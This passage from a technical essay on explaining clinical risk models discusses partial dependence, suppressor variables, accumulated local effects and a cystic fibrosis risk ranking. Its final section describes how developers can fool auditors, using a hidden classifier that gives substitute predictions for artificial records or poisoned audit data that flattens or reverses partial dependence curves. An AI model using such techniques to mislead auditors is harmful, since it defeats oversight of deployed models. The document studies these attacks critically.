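Here α is a positive scaling factor, 1/√(1 + (c × s₁/s₂)²). With the values from one of their illustrations (c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5), the slopes are 0.70 and −0.71. The suppressor, which carries no information about the outcome by itself, has the slightly steeper slope. The gradients have the same values. Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, also gives the suppressor a non-zero score.

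Wilming and colleagues count this as a failure because they define an important input as one with a statistical association with the outcome. It is not a failure for someone who wants to know what the network computes, because a classifier that subtracts a heartbeat uses the heartbeat channel and would do worse without it. Their result shows that not every coloured cell in the map marks a measurement that is related to the disease in its own right.

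For linear models, Haufe and colleagues suggest converting the weights into the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the two-visit example, this gives +0.0175 for the earlier score, the same value as in the last row of the table, and +0.0215 for the later one. A map of these values would show which measurements go together with a high predicted risk, but not that the formula responds to decline.

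It is uncertain how often suppression distorts real explanations. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that a range of explanation methods gave importance to suppressors, but it describes the effect as hard to estimate in practice and recommends building simulations for each field. The effect is probably common with repeated measurements, since any network that responds to change must subtract an earlier value from a later one.

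### Weights that the data do not determine

So far, the formula was known. A trained network learns its weights from data, and highly correlated visits may not contain enough information to determine them.

In the extreme case, no patient has the later test, and carry-forward imputation copies x1 into x2 for everyone. The weights (−0.03, 0.05) and (0.01, 0.01) then both add 0.02 to the risk for each unit of the score. Their predictions are identical, so no measure of accuracy can distinguish them, but the earlier cell of the map is negative with the first pair and positive with the second.

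The starting point of training determines which of them training reaches. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, begins with random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one according to the prediction errors and the values of its input. When the two inputs are identical, their weights receive identical adjustments, so the gap between the weights never changes. A run that starts at (−0.02, 0.06) ends at (−0.03, 0.05), while a run that starts at (0.03, 0.03) ends at (0.01, 0.01).

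A penalty on large weights, which MATCH-Net has, removes this dependence on the starting weights. Among all pairs of weights that add up to 0.02, the equal pair has the smallest sum of squares, so the penalty gradually makes the two weights equal. The penalty, rather than the patient data, therefore makes the earlier cell positive in every run. The choice of penalty also affected the explanations in Chen and colleagues' simulated search for cancer genes. When they replaced a penalty that picks single genes out of a correlated group with one that spreads weight over the group, the explanations spread credit over the group too.

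At a correlation of 0.95, the data contain only a little information about the gap. Suppose a researcher has one record from each of 1,737 patients, the number in MATCH-Net's data, and fits a linear regression to who fell ill. With an average risk of 10%, the standard error of the earlier score's weight is about 0.023, so an estimate of −0.03 would not be clearly different from zero. If the two scores were uncorrelated, the standard error would be 0.007. Even with the correlation, the sum of the two weights has a standard error of only about 0.007, so the data give a much more precise estimate of the effect of changing both scores than of changing just one.

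Large networks have many more weights that the training data can leave undetermined. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) tested networks for medical images, language and health records, among other uses. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed left their accuracy on ordinary test data unchanged but altered their performance on stress tests. The paper examined predictions, not saliency maps, but a map made by changing one visit at a time depends on how the network responds when neighbouring visits differ, and ordinary test data are a weak check of that response.

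### Predictions for patients who do not exist

A straight-line formula behaves the same way everywhere, whereas a neural network can do something quite different outside its training data. To imitate this, add one term to the formula:

g × max(0, x1 − x2 − 1)

The term is zero unless the patient has improved by more than one unit. Beyond that point it raises the risk by g for each further unit of improvement, which makes no medical sense.

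Real patients almost never activate the term. The difference between their two scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.32, so an improvement of 1 is more than three standard deviations from the average, and only about 0.08% of records exceed it. Partial dependence uses recombined records, in which the two scores are unrelated. The difference then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and about 24% of the recombined records activate the term.

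Where the term is active, it adds g to the gradient for x1 and subtracts g from the gradient for x2. Averaged over the scores that patients have, the partial-dependence slope for x1 therefore rises by about 0.24g. The average gradient over real records rises by only about 0.0008g. Setting g to 0.2 gives these slopes:

| | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier visit, partial-dependence slope | −0.030 | +0.018 |
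| Earlier visit, average gradient over real records | −0.030 | −0.030 |
| Later visit, partial-dependence slope | +0.050 | +0.002 |
| Later visit, average gradient over real records | +0.050 | +0.050 |

The earlier cell has changed sign and the later cell is now close to zero, although the predictions for 99.92% of patients are unchanged. A dataset with 1,737 records would contain one or two patients whose predicted risk changed, typically by less than 2 percentage points, so no test of accuracy would detect the difference. Developers can also exploit such terms deliberately, as later cases show.

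The term is invented, so it shows only that such a reversal is possible. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examines how trained models behave. It illustrates extrapolation with a model that receives both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status among the patients makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

In Hooker and Mentch's main simulation, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five of the inputs have a weight of 1, and two of those five have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests (which average many decision trees) and small neural networks on 2,000 records, then measured how much accuracy each model lost when they shuffled one input. Both kinds of model ranked the correlated pair above the other inputs with a weight of 1, and often above an input with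 a weight of 1.2. Linear regression ranked them correctly. The neural networks' partial dependence curves also varied more from one simulation to the next when the inputs were correlated.

In a simpler experiment, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data with two correlated inputs, only one of which affects the outcome. The networks' predictions agreed well near the training records and much less in the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low. The trouble arises because partial dependence takes many of its predictions from those corners.

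The damage from shuffling correlated inputs depends on the model. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-input simulation with their own software. Shuffling made the correlated inputs look more important to the random forest, but their importance to the neural network stayed close to its value with uncorrelated inputs. Shuffling gives the same result for the true formula, so this network seems to have extrapolated well. Borgonovo and colleagues still consider the result too high, but they object to what shuffling measures rather than to the network's predictions. They want to measure only the information that each input adds to the others, and by that standard the correct value falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the two inputs become correlated.

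Their Boston house-price example is a clearer case of failure. A regression with products of pairs of inputs explained about 92% of the variation in prices on test data. For a house worth $8,800, it predicted $6,000, but the Shapley value for the property tax rate was $448,000. Calculating that value required averaging predictions for impossible houses, including a predicted price of about minus $1 million. The problem was much smaller for a neural network and a random forest on the same data, although shuffling still inflated the network's importance scores.

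*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) provides the most direct evidence for partial dependence itself. The outcome was x1 + x2² plus noise, and the inputs lay close to the line x1 = x2. Apley generated 50 datasets of 200 records each and trained a network with ten hidden units on each dataset. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, but many of their partial dependence curves were so far off that Apley considered them of little use for understanding the true effects.

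These networks all had at most a few dozen inputs. MATCH-Net takes 22 covariates over five time steps, and most cells hold nearly the same value as a neighbouring cell. This creates many more corners with no data, though MATCH-Net's penalty on large weights may keep its output fairly smooth there.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects, asks only for small changes to real records. For the earlier score, its value at v is

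ALE(v) = ∫ (average gradient for x1 among patients with x1 = z) dz − constant

The integral runs from a value near the lowest score in the data up to v, and the constant makes the average of the curve zero.

In practice the calculation divides the range of x1 into intervals. For each patient whose x1 falls in an interval, the software predicts the risk with x1 at the upper edge and again at the lower edge, leaving everything else unchanged. It averages the differences within each interval, then adds up the averages from left to right. This takes two predictions per record, whereas a partial dependence curve with 50 points takes 50.

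For the linear two-visit formula, the resulting line has a slope of −0.03. The slope stays negative when every record is nearly real, so extrapolation does not cause the negative sign. Taking differences within the same patient preserves it. A simple average of the predictions for patients with a given earlier score, which Apley calls an M plot, would rise by 0.0175 per unit of that score.

The extra term hardly changes the slope when the intervals are narrow. For patients with an earlier score of 0, it adds about 0.0007g, compared with 0.16g for partial dependence. In Apley's simulation, the accumulated local effects were close to the truth for all 50 networks.

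Wide intervals bring the problem back. If the software divides patients into ten groups of equal size, the top group contains everyone with an earlier score above 1.28, and its upper edge is the highest score in the data, perhaps 3. For a patient with scores of 1.4 and 1.3, the software then computes a prediction as if the scores were 3 and 1.3, which activates the extra term. Narrow intervals avoid this but contain few patients each.

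Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, confirm that sample size matters more for accumulated local effects than for partial dependence. Their simulations compare both methods' estimates with the effects in the true formula, for several kinds of models and data. In a smaller comparison for survival models, Sol (2023), in *Demystifying Black-Box Survival Models*, found that accumulated local effects became less accurate at moderate or high correlations, while partial dependence did not. This result is a reason not to assume that accumulated local effects, the newer method, are always better, but Sol's bachelor's thesis is weaker evidence than the work of Apley and of Heiß and colleagues.

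Accumulated local effects depend on the patients as well as the network. Apley considers a model whose output is x1 × x2, where the inputs have correlation ρ. The partial dependence of x1 is flat, because opposite effects cancel in the recombined records. The accumulated local effect is ρ × (x1² − 1), a U-shaped curve. Patients with a high x1 mostly have a high x2, so a further rise in x1 increases the output for them, while for patients with a low x1 it decreases the output. Apley thinks it is unclear which summary is more meaningful and advises looking at both inputs together. Two hospitals that use the same network could therefore get different curves if one sees its patients more often.

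### Whether predictions for impossible patients belong in the explanation

Defenders of partial dependence can reasonably reply that if a network predicts a higher risk for impossible patients, an accurate account of the network should include that, however little data there is.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) makes the corresponding argument for Shapley values. Setting one input by hand does not change the others, so the average should use their ordinary distribution. The paper aims to discourage researchers from "improving" Shapley software by making it follow the correlations more closely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk management, take the opposite view. They object that breaking the correlations produces implausibly large scores for correlated inputs, as happened with the Boston house.

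The two-visit example partly supports the reply. The formulas with and without the extra term are different functions, and their partial-dependence slopes correctly differ. The difference could matter to patients if, for example, a new drug improved many people's scores by more than one unit. Such records, previously one in 1,300, would become common, and the formula would give the patients who responded best an unexpectedly high risk. A typing error at one visit could also activate the term. Someone checking a network before a hospital adopts it should want to know about this, but an average over real records would hide it.

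But a partial-dependence slope is a poor way to find such a fault. The +0.018 in the table combines a slope of −0.03 in three quarters of the recombined records with +0.17 in the rest, yet it looks like an ordinary modest effect. Separate slopes for realistic and unrealistic records would expose the problem.

The reply is also weaker when the map is meant to support a general claim. Jarrett and colleagues use their maps to suggest what convolutions help a network learn. If retrained networks give different predictions in the empty corners, as Hooker and Mentch's 100 networks did, a slope taken largely from those corners may accurately describe one training run, but it is weak evidence about convolutional networks in general.

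### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to change correlated visits together. In the example, raising both scores by one unit adds 2 points of risk. The extra term does not affect this result, because the difference between the scores stays the same, and the data determine the sum of the weights fairly precisely. But the method cannot show whether the network responds to decline, which was the interesting question about MATCH-Net.

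Recoding the inputs as a level and a trend keeps that question open. Let the level be the average of the two scores and the trend be x2 − x1. The formula becomes

risk = 0.10 + 0.02 × level + 0.04 × trend

If both visits have the same spread, level and trend are uncorrelated. If the data are also normally distributed, level and trend are independent, so combining one patient's level with another's trend gives a record as realistic as any other. The extra term is then active in 0.08% of recombined records, the same share as in real ones. The network doesn't need retraining, because the software can convert any chosen level and trend back into two scores (level − trend/2 and level + trend/2) and pass those to the network.

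The trend's slope depends on how one defines the level. It is 0.04 when the level is the average score, 0.03 when it is the latest score, and 0.05 when it is the earlier score. The level's slope is 0.02 in all three cases. A map of levels and trends should therefore include the definition of level. A window of five visits also contains patterns beyond a level and a trend, such as a fall followed by a recovery, and reducing the window to two numbers would hide how the network responds to such patterns.

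Recoding doesn't solve the problem of copied values, but it makes the problem visible. If every later score is a copy of the earlier one, every trend is zero, so the data clearly contain no information about the trend's effect. In the original coding, the reader would see only two cells with plausible colours.

Conditional sampling replaces a score only with values that are realistic given the rest of the record, which greatly reduces the importance scores. Shuffling the earlier scores among all patients produces a mean squared change in the predictions of 0.0018, and shuffling the later scores produces a change of 0.0050. Shuffling both while keeping each patient's pair together produces a change of only 0.0011. Each visit alone seems to matter more than the two combined because shuffling one of them creates large artificial declines and recoveries. If the replacement scores come from patients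 with a similar score at the other visit, the changes for the earlier and later scores fall to about 0.0002 and 0.0005.

These lower figures measure what each visit adds to the other, so a network could depend heavily on a test even if the figure for every visit were low. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated inputs together, then retraining the model and measuring the loss of accuracy. Importance scores of this kind also have no sign, so they could not confirm a negative early cell.

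Sampling realistic values requires a model of how the inputs depend on one another. Borgonovo and colleagues first transform each input to follow a normal distribution and predict it from the others. They then shuffle the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and reverse the transformation. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the transformed inputs are jointly normal. Records with carried-forward values violate this condition because many of their neighbouring scores are exactly equal. The procedure would introduce small differences between these scores.

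Averaging gradients over the real records requires no artificial patients and no model of the inputs. In the example, it recovers −0.03 and +0.05 even with the extra term. Its weakness, according to Hooker and Mentch, is that gradients can be small at every observed record when the network has a sharp threshold between them. The predictions may then vary a lot for reasons the gradients don't reveal.

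None of these methods can determine weights that the data leave open. Retraining the network with several random seeds can reveal the problem, because undetermined cells should change from run to run. Heiß and colleagues prove that the variance of a partial dependence curve across retrained models is no greater than the average variance of the models' predictions on the recombined records, so models that agree on those records must also give similar curves. They also find that averaging curves over the models from cross-validation reduces the error from this variance, especially for models that overfit.

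Agreement between seeds can still mislead. With copied scores and a penalty on large weights, every run ends near (0.01, 0.01), so the early cell's positive sign looks well established if only the seed is changed. Retraining with a weaker penalty, and on different samples of patients, would show that the sign is not well established.

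## The ranking of cystic fibrosis risk factors from Dynamic-DeepHit

Like the two-visit example, the data behind Dynamic-DeepHit contain inputs that carry nearly the same information. There are several such pairs, including body weight and body mass index. Lee and colleagues, two of whom also worked on MATCH-Net, trained the network to predict death in people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that gradually damages the lungs. They used partial dependence to rank the covariates by influence, and supported the ranking by noting that it agreed with medical knowledge.

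The data come from the UK Cystic Fibrosis Registry and cover 5,883 adults, seen about once a year between 2009 and 2015. Of the 90 covariates, 79 can change over time. During the study 491 people died of respiratory failure and 114 of other causes, such as liver failure or complications of a transplant. These are competing risks, because someone who dies of one cause cannot die of the other. The other 5,278 records are censored.

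The network combines a patient's earlier visits into a weighted summary. It passes the summary and the latest visit to two smaller networks, one for each cause of death, and returns the probability of death from each cause in each future month. Adding the monthly probabilities gives, for example, the risk of respiratory death within five years. Lee and colleagues tested these risks on pairs of patients aged 40, where one died of respiratory failure within five years and the other lived longer. The network gave the higher risk to the patient who died first in 96% of pairs, compared with 92% for the best competing model.

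### Three ways to turn a curve into a number

Lee and colleagues calculate the partial dependence at a covariate's lowest and highest values and take the difference:

influence = PD(highest value) − PD(lowest value)

The printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, but this version fits the paper's explanation that a plus sign means a higher value raises the risk. The researchers specify a five-year horizon, while the MATCH-Net paper gives none for its map. They don't specify whether the chosen value replaces all of a patient's measurements or only the latest one. Each covariate gets a single number, so the ranking cannot show whether early and late measurements have opposite effects.

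A brain-imaging study from the same year as MATCH-Net used another summary. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of severity and treatment outcome for ASD from fMRI*, predicted the severity of autism and the response to treatment from brain scans. They coloured each brain region red or blue for a positive or negative influence. For their tree-based models, the influence was a signed variance:

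influence = (sign of the correlation between PD(v) and v) × (variance of PD(v))

An invented curve shows how much the choice of summary matters. Suppose the partial dependence of risk on body mass index is U-shaped, because both very thin and very heavy patients do badly:

| Body mass index | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% | 12% |

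The three measures of influence disagree on the sign for the same body mass index curve. At a body mass index of about 22, which is typical for an adult with cystic fibrosis, the slope is −0.5 percentage points per unit, so gaining a little weight lowers the risk. The change in risk from the lowest to the highest body mass index is zero, which would put body mass index at the bottom of the ranking. The signed variance is +7.8 squared percentage points, because the curve varies a lot and its correlation with body mass index is very slightly positive (0.05).

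When a curve bends like this, a small change in one part of it can flip the sign of the signed variance. If the risk at 28 were 6% instead of 8%, the correlation would be slightly negative and the influence would be −9.0. On the brain map, such a flip would turn a region from strong red to strong blue. The minimum-to-maximum summary depends entirely on the two most extreme values in the data, so a single error like the impossible intracranial volume in the MATCH-Net data could change a covariate's rank.

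### The five-year ranking

These are the 15 covariates with the most influence on the predicted risk of respiratory death:

| Rank | Covariate | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | FEV1 % predicted | −0.033 |
| 2 | Days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital | +0.032 |
| 3 | Gram-negative infection | −0.029 |
| 4 | FEV1 | −0.026 |
| 5 | Weight | −0.026 |
| 6 | Body mass index | −0.025 |
| 7 | Colonic stricture (a narrowed bowel) | −0.024 |
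| 8 | Oral hypoglycaemic agents (diabetes tablets) | −0.019 |
| 9 | Class IV mutation | −0.017 |
| 10 | *Burkholderia cepacia* infection | +0.016 |
| 11 | Gastrointestinal bleeding, non-variceal | −0.016 |
| 12 | Continuous oxygen | +0.015 |
| 13 | Dornase (a drug that thins mucus) | −0.015 |
| 14 | Days of intravenous antibiotics at home | +0.014 |
| 15 | Oxygen at night | +0.013 |

FEV1 is the volume of air a person can blow out in one second, and FEV1 % predicted compares it with the volume expected for a healthy person of similar age, sex and build. The −0.033 means that raising everybody's FEV1 % predicted from the lowest value in the data to the highest lowers the average predicted risk by 3.3 percentage points.

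A difference of 3.3 points is surprisingly small for the best-known risk factor in the disease. Alaa and van der Schaar (2018), in *Prognostication and Risk Factors for Cystic Fibrosis via Automated Machine Learning*, studied 4,064 adults from the same registry. Within three years, 48% of those whose FEV1 was below 30% of the predicted value had died or had a lung transplant, compared with about 3% of those at 50% or above. Lee and colleagues do not count a transplant as an event, but this can hardly explain a gap of 45 points rather than 3.3. The likelier reason is that partial dependence changes one covariate and leaves the patient's other signs of illness as they were.

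One of those other signs is FEV1 in litres, which is ranked separately. If a patient's FEV1 is one litre, it stays at one litre when the software sets FEV1 % predicted to its maximum, so the record describes very sick and very healthy lungs at once. Two more lung measurements in the data, best FEV1 and best FEV1 % predicted, are not in the top 15. Yet in Alaa and van der Schaar's data, the median best FEV1 was 2.57 litres among patients who did well and 1.2 litres among those who died or had a transplant. The absence of these two measurements from the top 15 is weak evidence about whether lung function matters, because influence can be split between correlated inputs or shift from one to another.

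Weight and body mass index are related even more closely. Body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, so for an adult of fixed height each determines the other. An adult who is 1.68 m tall and weighs 63 kg has a body mass index of 22.3. Setting the index to 15 without changing the weight implies a height of 2.05 m. Nearly every record used to compute these two entries is therefore impossible.

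Changing the two variables in each pair together, as with the two visits in the previous section, might give a different order. If the effects added up, the two FEV1 entries would total −0.059, weight and body mass index −0.051, and the two kinds of antibiotic days +0.046. Antibiotics in hospital would then no longer be almost level with lung function. But the effects may not add up, and finding out would require a new calculation with the network.

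The exact order is doubtful in any case. Lee and colleagues trained the network on five random splits of the data, but they give no spread for the influences. A lead of 0.033 over 0.032 could easily reverse in another split. They also find that antibiotic days in hospital influence the risk of death from other causes more than FEV1 % predicted does, but that order could reverse just as easily, because the values are +0.014 and −0.012 and the dataset has only 114 such deaths.

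### Odd entries

Lee and colleagues discuss six of the 15 entries: FEV1 % predicted, both kinds of antibiotic days, weight, body mass index and *Burkholderia cepacia*, a rare but dangerous lung infection. All six fit what doctors know about the disease. So do four entries the paper does not discuss: FEV1 in litres, the two oxygen entries and the Class IV mutation, which usually causes milder disease. The remaining five, also not discussed, all have a minus sign. Taken literally, four of these signs mean that a patient is safer with a Gram-negative infection, a narrowed bowel, diabetes that needs tablets, or bleeding in the gut. The fifth sign, for dornase, could reflect a real benefit.

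Alaa and van der Schaar's counts help explain some of this. Overall, 9.4% of their patients died or had a transplant within three years.

| Covariate | Influence in Dynamic-DeepHit | Patients with it in 2012 | Died or had a transplant within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-negative infection | −0.029 | 18 | 22% |
| Class IV mutation | −0.017 | 188 | 2% |
| *Burkholderia cepacia* | +0.016 | 211 | 17% |
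| Non-variceal bleeding | −0.016 | 5 | 20% |
| Continuous oxygen | +0.015 | 88 | 85% |
| Dornase | −0.015 | 2,354 | 13% |
| Oxygen at night | +0.013 | 90 | 53% |

The third most influential covariate in the ranking applied to only 18 people. Its label must mean Gram-negative bacteria that have no entry of their own, because *Burkholderia cepacia* and the very common *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* are also Gram-negative. Four of the 18 had a bad outcome, which is compatible with a true risk anywhere between about 6% and 48%. Lee and colleagues used more years of data, so their network was probably trained on a few more cases, but that is still very little data for learning even the direction of the effect.

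The minimum-to-maximum summary moves such covariates up the ranking. For a yes-or-no covariate such as the infection, it compares the predictions if every patient had it with the predictions if nobody did, however rare it is. A slope per standard deviation would shrink the infection's influence from 2.9 percentage points to about 0.2, because the standard deviation is only 0.066 with 18 cases among 4,064 people. If the range of FEV1 % predicted spans five standard deviations, its influence would shrink to about 0.7 points. The infection would then have less than a third of the influence of FEV1 % predicted, instead of nearly nine tenths.

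Rescaling could also have created the large effect. If Lee and colleagues divided every covariate by its standard deviation, as Jarrett and colleagues did, a patient with the infection has an input 15 standard deviations higher than a patient without it. Even a small weight left over from random initialization would then change the predicted risk considerably.

Competition between causes of death is a less likely explanation. A covariate that raises the risk of death from liver failure can lower the risk of respiratory death, because fewer people live long enough to die that way. But Gram-negative infection, colonic stricture and diabetes tablets have minus signs for both kinds of death.

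Dornase is different because more than half the patients take it. Patients who take it have worse outcomes than those who don't (13% against 5%), presumably because doctors prescribe it to sicker patients. The minus sign may mean that, among equally sick patients, those on dornase do better. It may also be a by-product of correlations with the other covariates, as with the suppressor variables in the previous section.

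### Antibiotics mark severity

Intravenous antibiotics have a positive value (+0.032), although they treat dangerous infections. Doctors give them to people who are already very ill, so the positive value is no reason to withhold them. Alaa and van der Schaar accordingly describe courses of intravenous antibiotics as proxies for infection.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated a similar case in which diabetes causes kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin, while insulin has no effect on the kidneys. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated patients, leaving diabetes out of the inputs. Insulin became the most important predictor because it was the only sign of diabetes in those inputs. Taking patients off insulin would not protect their kidneys and would probably harm them.

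Antibiotic days also depend on doctors' treatment habits. *External validity of machine learning-based prognostic scores for cystic fibrosis* (Qin, Alaa and colleagues, 2023) compared British and Canadian adults whose median FEV1 was similar, at 69% and 66% of the predicted value. In the UK, 37% had received intravenous antibiotics at home and 46% had been in hospital, compared with 17% and 21% in Canada. Some of this difference may reflect better health in Canada, where patients were expected to live longer. If some of it reflects different treatment habits, the same number of antibiotic days indicates a different degree of illness in each country, and an influence calculated from British records would not apply to Canadian patients.

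### Agreement with medical knowledge as evidence

Agreement with medical knowledge is evidence that an explanation is faithful to the network only if an unfaithful explanation would be less likely to agree. In Alaa and van der Schaar's data, lung function, antibiotic days and weight all differ strongly between the patients who died and those who lived. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore also put these factors near the top of the ranking, without using any information about Dynamic-DeepHit.

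Medical knowledge can also explain either sign for a treatment. A plus sign for antibiotics means that sicker people receive them, while a minus sign for dornase could mean that the drug works. If the signs were reversed, the same two explanations would still work, so agreement with medical knowledge is weak evidence for these entries.

It also matters which entries the paper discusses. Lee and colleagues point out that variceal bleeding, a strong sign of liver failure, raises the predicted risk of death from other causes. Its influence is +0.007, and only six people in Alaa and van der Schaar's data had this type of bleeding. The paper does not mention non-variceal bleeding, which has a larger influence on respiratory death, with an implausible sign, and occurred in about as few patients. A fair test would have fixed the expected sign of each covariate in advance and counted the failures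 as well as the successes. Zhuang and colleagues likewise support their brain maps by noting that the selected regions match earlier findings.

Disagreement with medical knowledge doesn't prove that a model is faulty either. In the kidney simulation, old age causes kidney disease, but the model predicted lower risks for older patients. The simulated data covered only people in hospital, and older people are often admitted for other reasons, while younger people are more often admitted because of their kidneys. The model had learned a real pattern in these patients. It was also well calibrated and ranked 80% of pairs correctly in 100,000 new patients. Carriero and colleagues conclude that explanations are a poor way to judge whether a model makes medical sense.

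The odd entries in the cystic fibrosis ranking could therefore be accurate. For the rarest covariates, chance is a simpler explanation. Comparing the signs across the five trained versions of the network could help test it. Later deletion tests on hospital records measure more directly how much plausible explanations differ from faithful ones.

### False confidence and the case for explanations

Researchers disagree about whether doctors should see such a ranking at all. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue against relying on explanations for individual patients in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. In their reply, *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the objection that explanations can be useful as general descriptions of a model, but that a doctor often cannot tell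 whether the explanation for one patient is sensible and has to rely on unwarranted intuition. A list headed by lung function can give a doctor false confidence, because it looks right whether or not it explains this patient's prediction. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

The ranking averages over thousands of patients, so it is the kind of explanation Ghassemi and colleagues find more acceptable. Lee and colleagues introduce it, however, by observing that clinicians often want an explanation of a particular patient's prediction, which an average cannot provide. They also describe a patient who died of respiratory failure, and they link a steep rise in that patient's predicted risk at about age 23 to a sudden increase in antibiotic days. They may be right, but other measurements could have worsened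 at the same visit, and the average ranking does not separate their effects for one patient.

Cinà and colleagues answer that the objection applies mainly to images. If a map highlights a kidney in a scan, nobody knows whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same pixels. In a health record, each input has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction can consider whether that is reasonable. They add that doctors already weigh conflicting test results, and that an explanation would be one more piece of information. Because people misuse explanations as they do p-values, they recommend training rather than abandoning either.

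The cystic fibrosis ranking supports part of this reply. A reader can see that seventh place is strange for colonic stricture, but could not make that judgement about an unnamed pixel. However, a clear label does not show what the network has learned from the covariate. "Days of intravenous antibiotics" may stand for infection, general frailty or a hospital's usual practice, so a doctor who recognises the words could still misunderstand the prediction.

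Cinà and colleagues also suggest that developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before an expensive trial. This is the weakest part of their case, because doing so could have eliminated the accurate kidney model. An odd entry in a ranking is a better reason to investigate a model than to reject it. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) similarly warns that doctors may wrongly dismiss a model when its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge.

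Both sides could accept that use. A developer who saw Gram-negative infection ranked third could count the patients who had it, retrain the network without the rarest covariates and check whether its accuracy changed. Cinà and colleagues would also let trained doctors consult explanations for their own patients, provided that the network had already passed a proper evaluation. By Cinà and colleagues' account, Ghassemi and colleagues would object to this further use. A doctor treating someone with a narrowed bowel cannot reliably tell whether the −0.024 applies to that patient.

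## Models built to produce misleading partial dependence plots

The odd entries in the cystic fibrosis ranking probably arose by accident, but a developer could produce them on purpose. A partial dependence curve depends on the model's predictions for recombined records and on the patient data used to make those records. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) manipulate the predictions in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, while Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) manipulate the data in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*. Both groups consider a developer who wants to hide something from an auditor, such as an insurance price that depends on a characteristic that should not affect it.

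### Different answers for impossible records

Xin and colleagues start with a finished model and add a classifier that detects unrealistic records. They train the classifier on real records mixed with artificial ones, which they make by drawing each input separately from the values in the data. Each value in an artificial record is therefore realistic, and only the combination of values can show that the record is artificial. The combined system returns the original model's prediction unless the classifier labels the record artificial, in which case it returns a substitute that moves the partial dependence curve to where the developer wants it.

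One of their examples predicts how often drivers make insurance claims. Huang, in *Why AI interpretations might be lying to you*, shows the curve for the driver's age rising from 0.140 to 0.160 before the attack and lying almost flat at about 0.142 afterwards. Suppose that at some age the original model predicts an average of 0.160 for the recombined records that look real, and that 40% of them do (an invented share). The substitute then has to satisfy

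0.4 × 0.160 + 0.6 × substitute = 0.142

which gives 0.130, an unremarkable prediction. The developer repeats the calculation for each age on the plot. If 95% of the recombined records looked real, the substitute would have to be −0.2, and nobody makes a negative number of claims. The attack therefore needs a good supply of unrealistic records.

Xin and colleagues tried it on three datasets, none of them clinical:

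| Data | Original model | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 French car insurance records | Boosted decision trees | Up to 0.92 between the driver's age and another input |
| 5,836 offenders screened in Florida (the COMPAS data) | Neural network | Up to 0.58 between age and another input |
| Simulated data with six inputs | Neural network | 0.3 between every pair |

In the insurance data, they flattened the curves for the driver's age and the vehicle's value. In the COMPAS data, they flattened the curves for age and race. To change two curves at once, they added another classifier that predicts which input the plotting software has altered.

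In the simulation, the system kept 92.09% of the original model's predictions for real records. For the two real datasets, Xin and colleagues say it kept almost all of them and show the share only in graphs. The developer can adjust this share, since a classifier that labels more records as artificial gives a flatter curve but changes more predictions for real records.

Changing 8% of predictions could be hard to hide in a clinic. Only about 2% of the windows in the MATCH-Net data are positive, and the classifier may misclassify a patient who declines unusually fast as artificial. If such patients received the substitute predictions, the network's accuracy would drop noticeably.

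### Altered patient data

Baniecki and colleagues change the dataset that the developer gives the auditor, but not the model or the column for the input being explained. The three-patient formula from the first section shows why changing the other columns is enough. At a memory score of 25, the partial-dependence slope is −0.02 × (8 − average hippocampal volume), or −4 percentage points per point of memory. Adding 1 cm³ to every hippocampal volume in the dataset halves the slope to −2 without changing the formula.

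This works because the formula multiplies the two inputs. If it added their effects, a larger hippocampus would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its slope.

For neural networks, Baniecki and colleagues use gradient descent to adjust the data instead of the weights. For other models, they use a genetic algorithm. It keeps a collection of altered datasets, adds random noise to them, swaps columns between them, and preferentially selects the ones whose curves are closest to the target.

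They tested the gradient version on feedforward neural networks with two datasets, a synthetic one and a public clinical dataset on heart disease with 13 inputs. They could reverse the direction of a curve in both. When they aimed only for the largest possible change, repeated runs tended to end at one of two opposite curves.

Larger networks were generally easier to fool. Baniecki and colleagues report the mean squared distance between the original and altered curves, after removing any overall shift up or down. They state that the figures in one of their tables are multiplied by a million. If that is true of all their heart disease figures, the age curve moved by about 0.3 percentage points for a network with one layer of eight units and 1.2 points for one with three layers of 128. In a separate comparison using the genetic algorithm, a neural network's curve moved by about 2.2 points and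 a linear model's by 0.1.

These shifts are small, but so are the effects reported in clinical explanations. The 15 largest influences in the cystic fibrosis ranking were between 1.3 and 3.3 percentage points.

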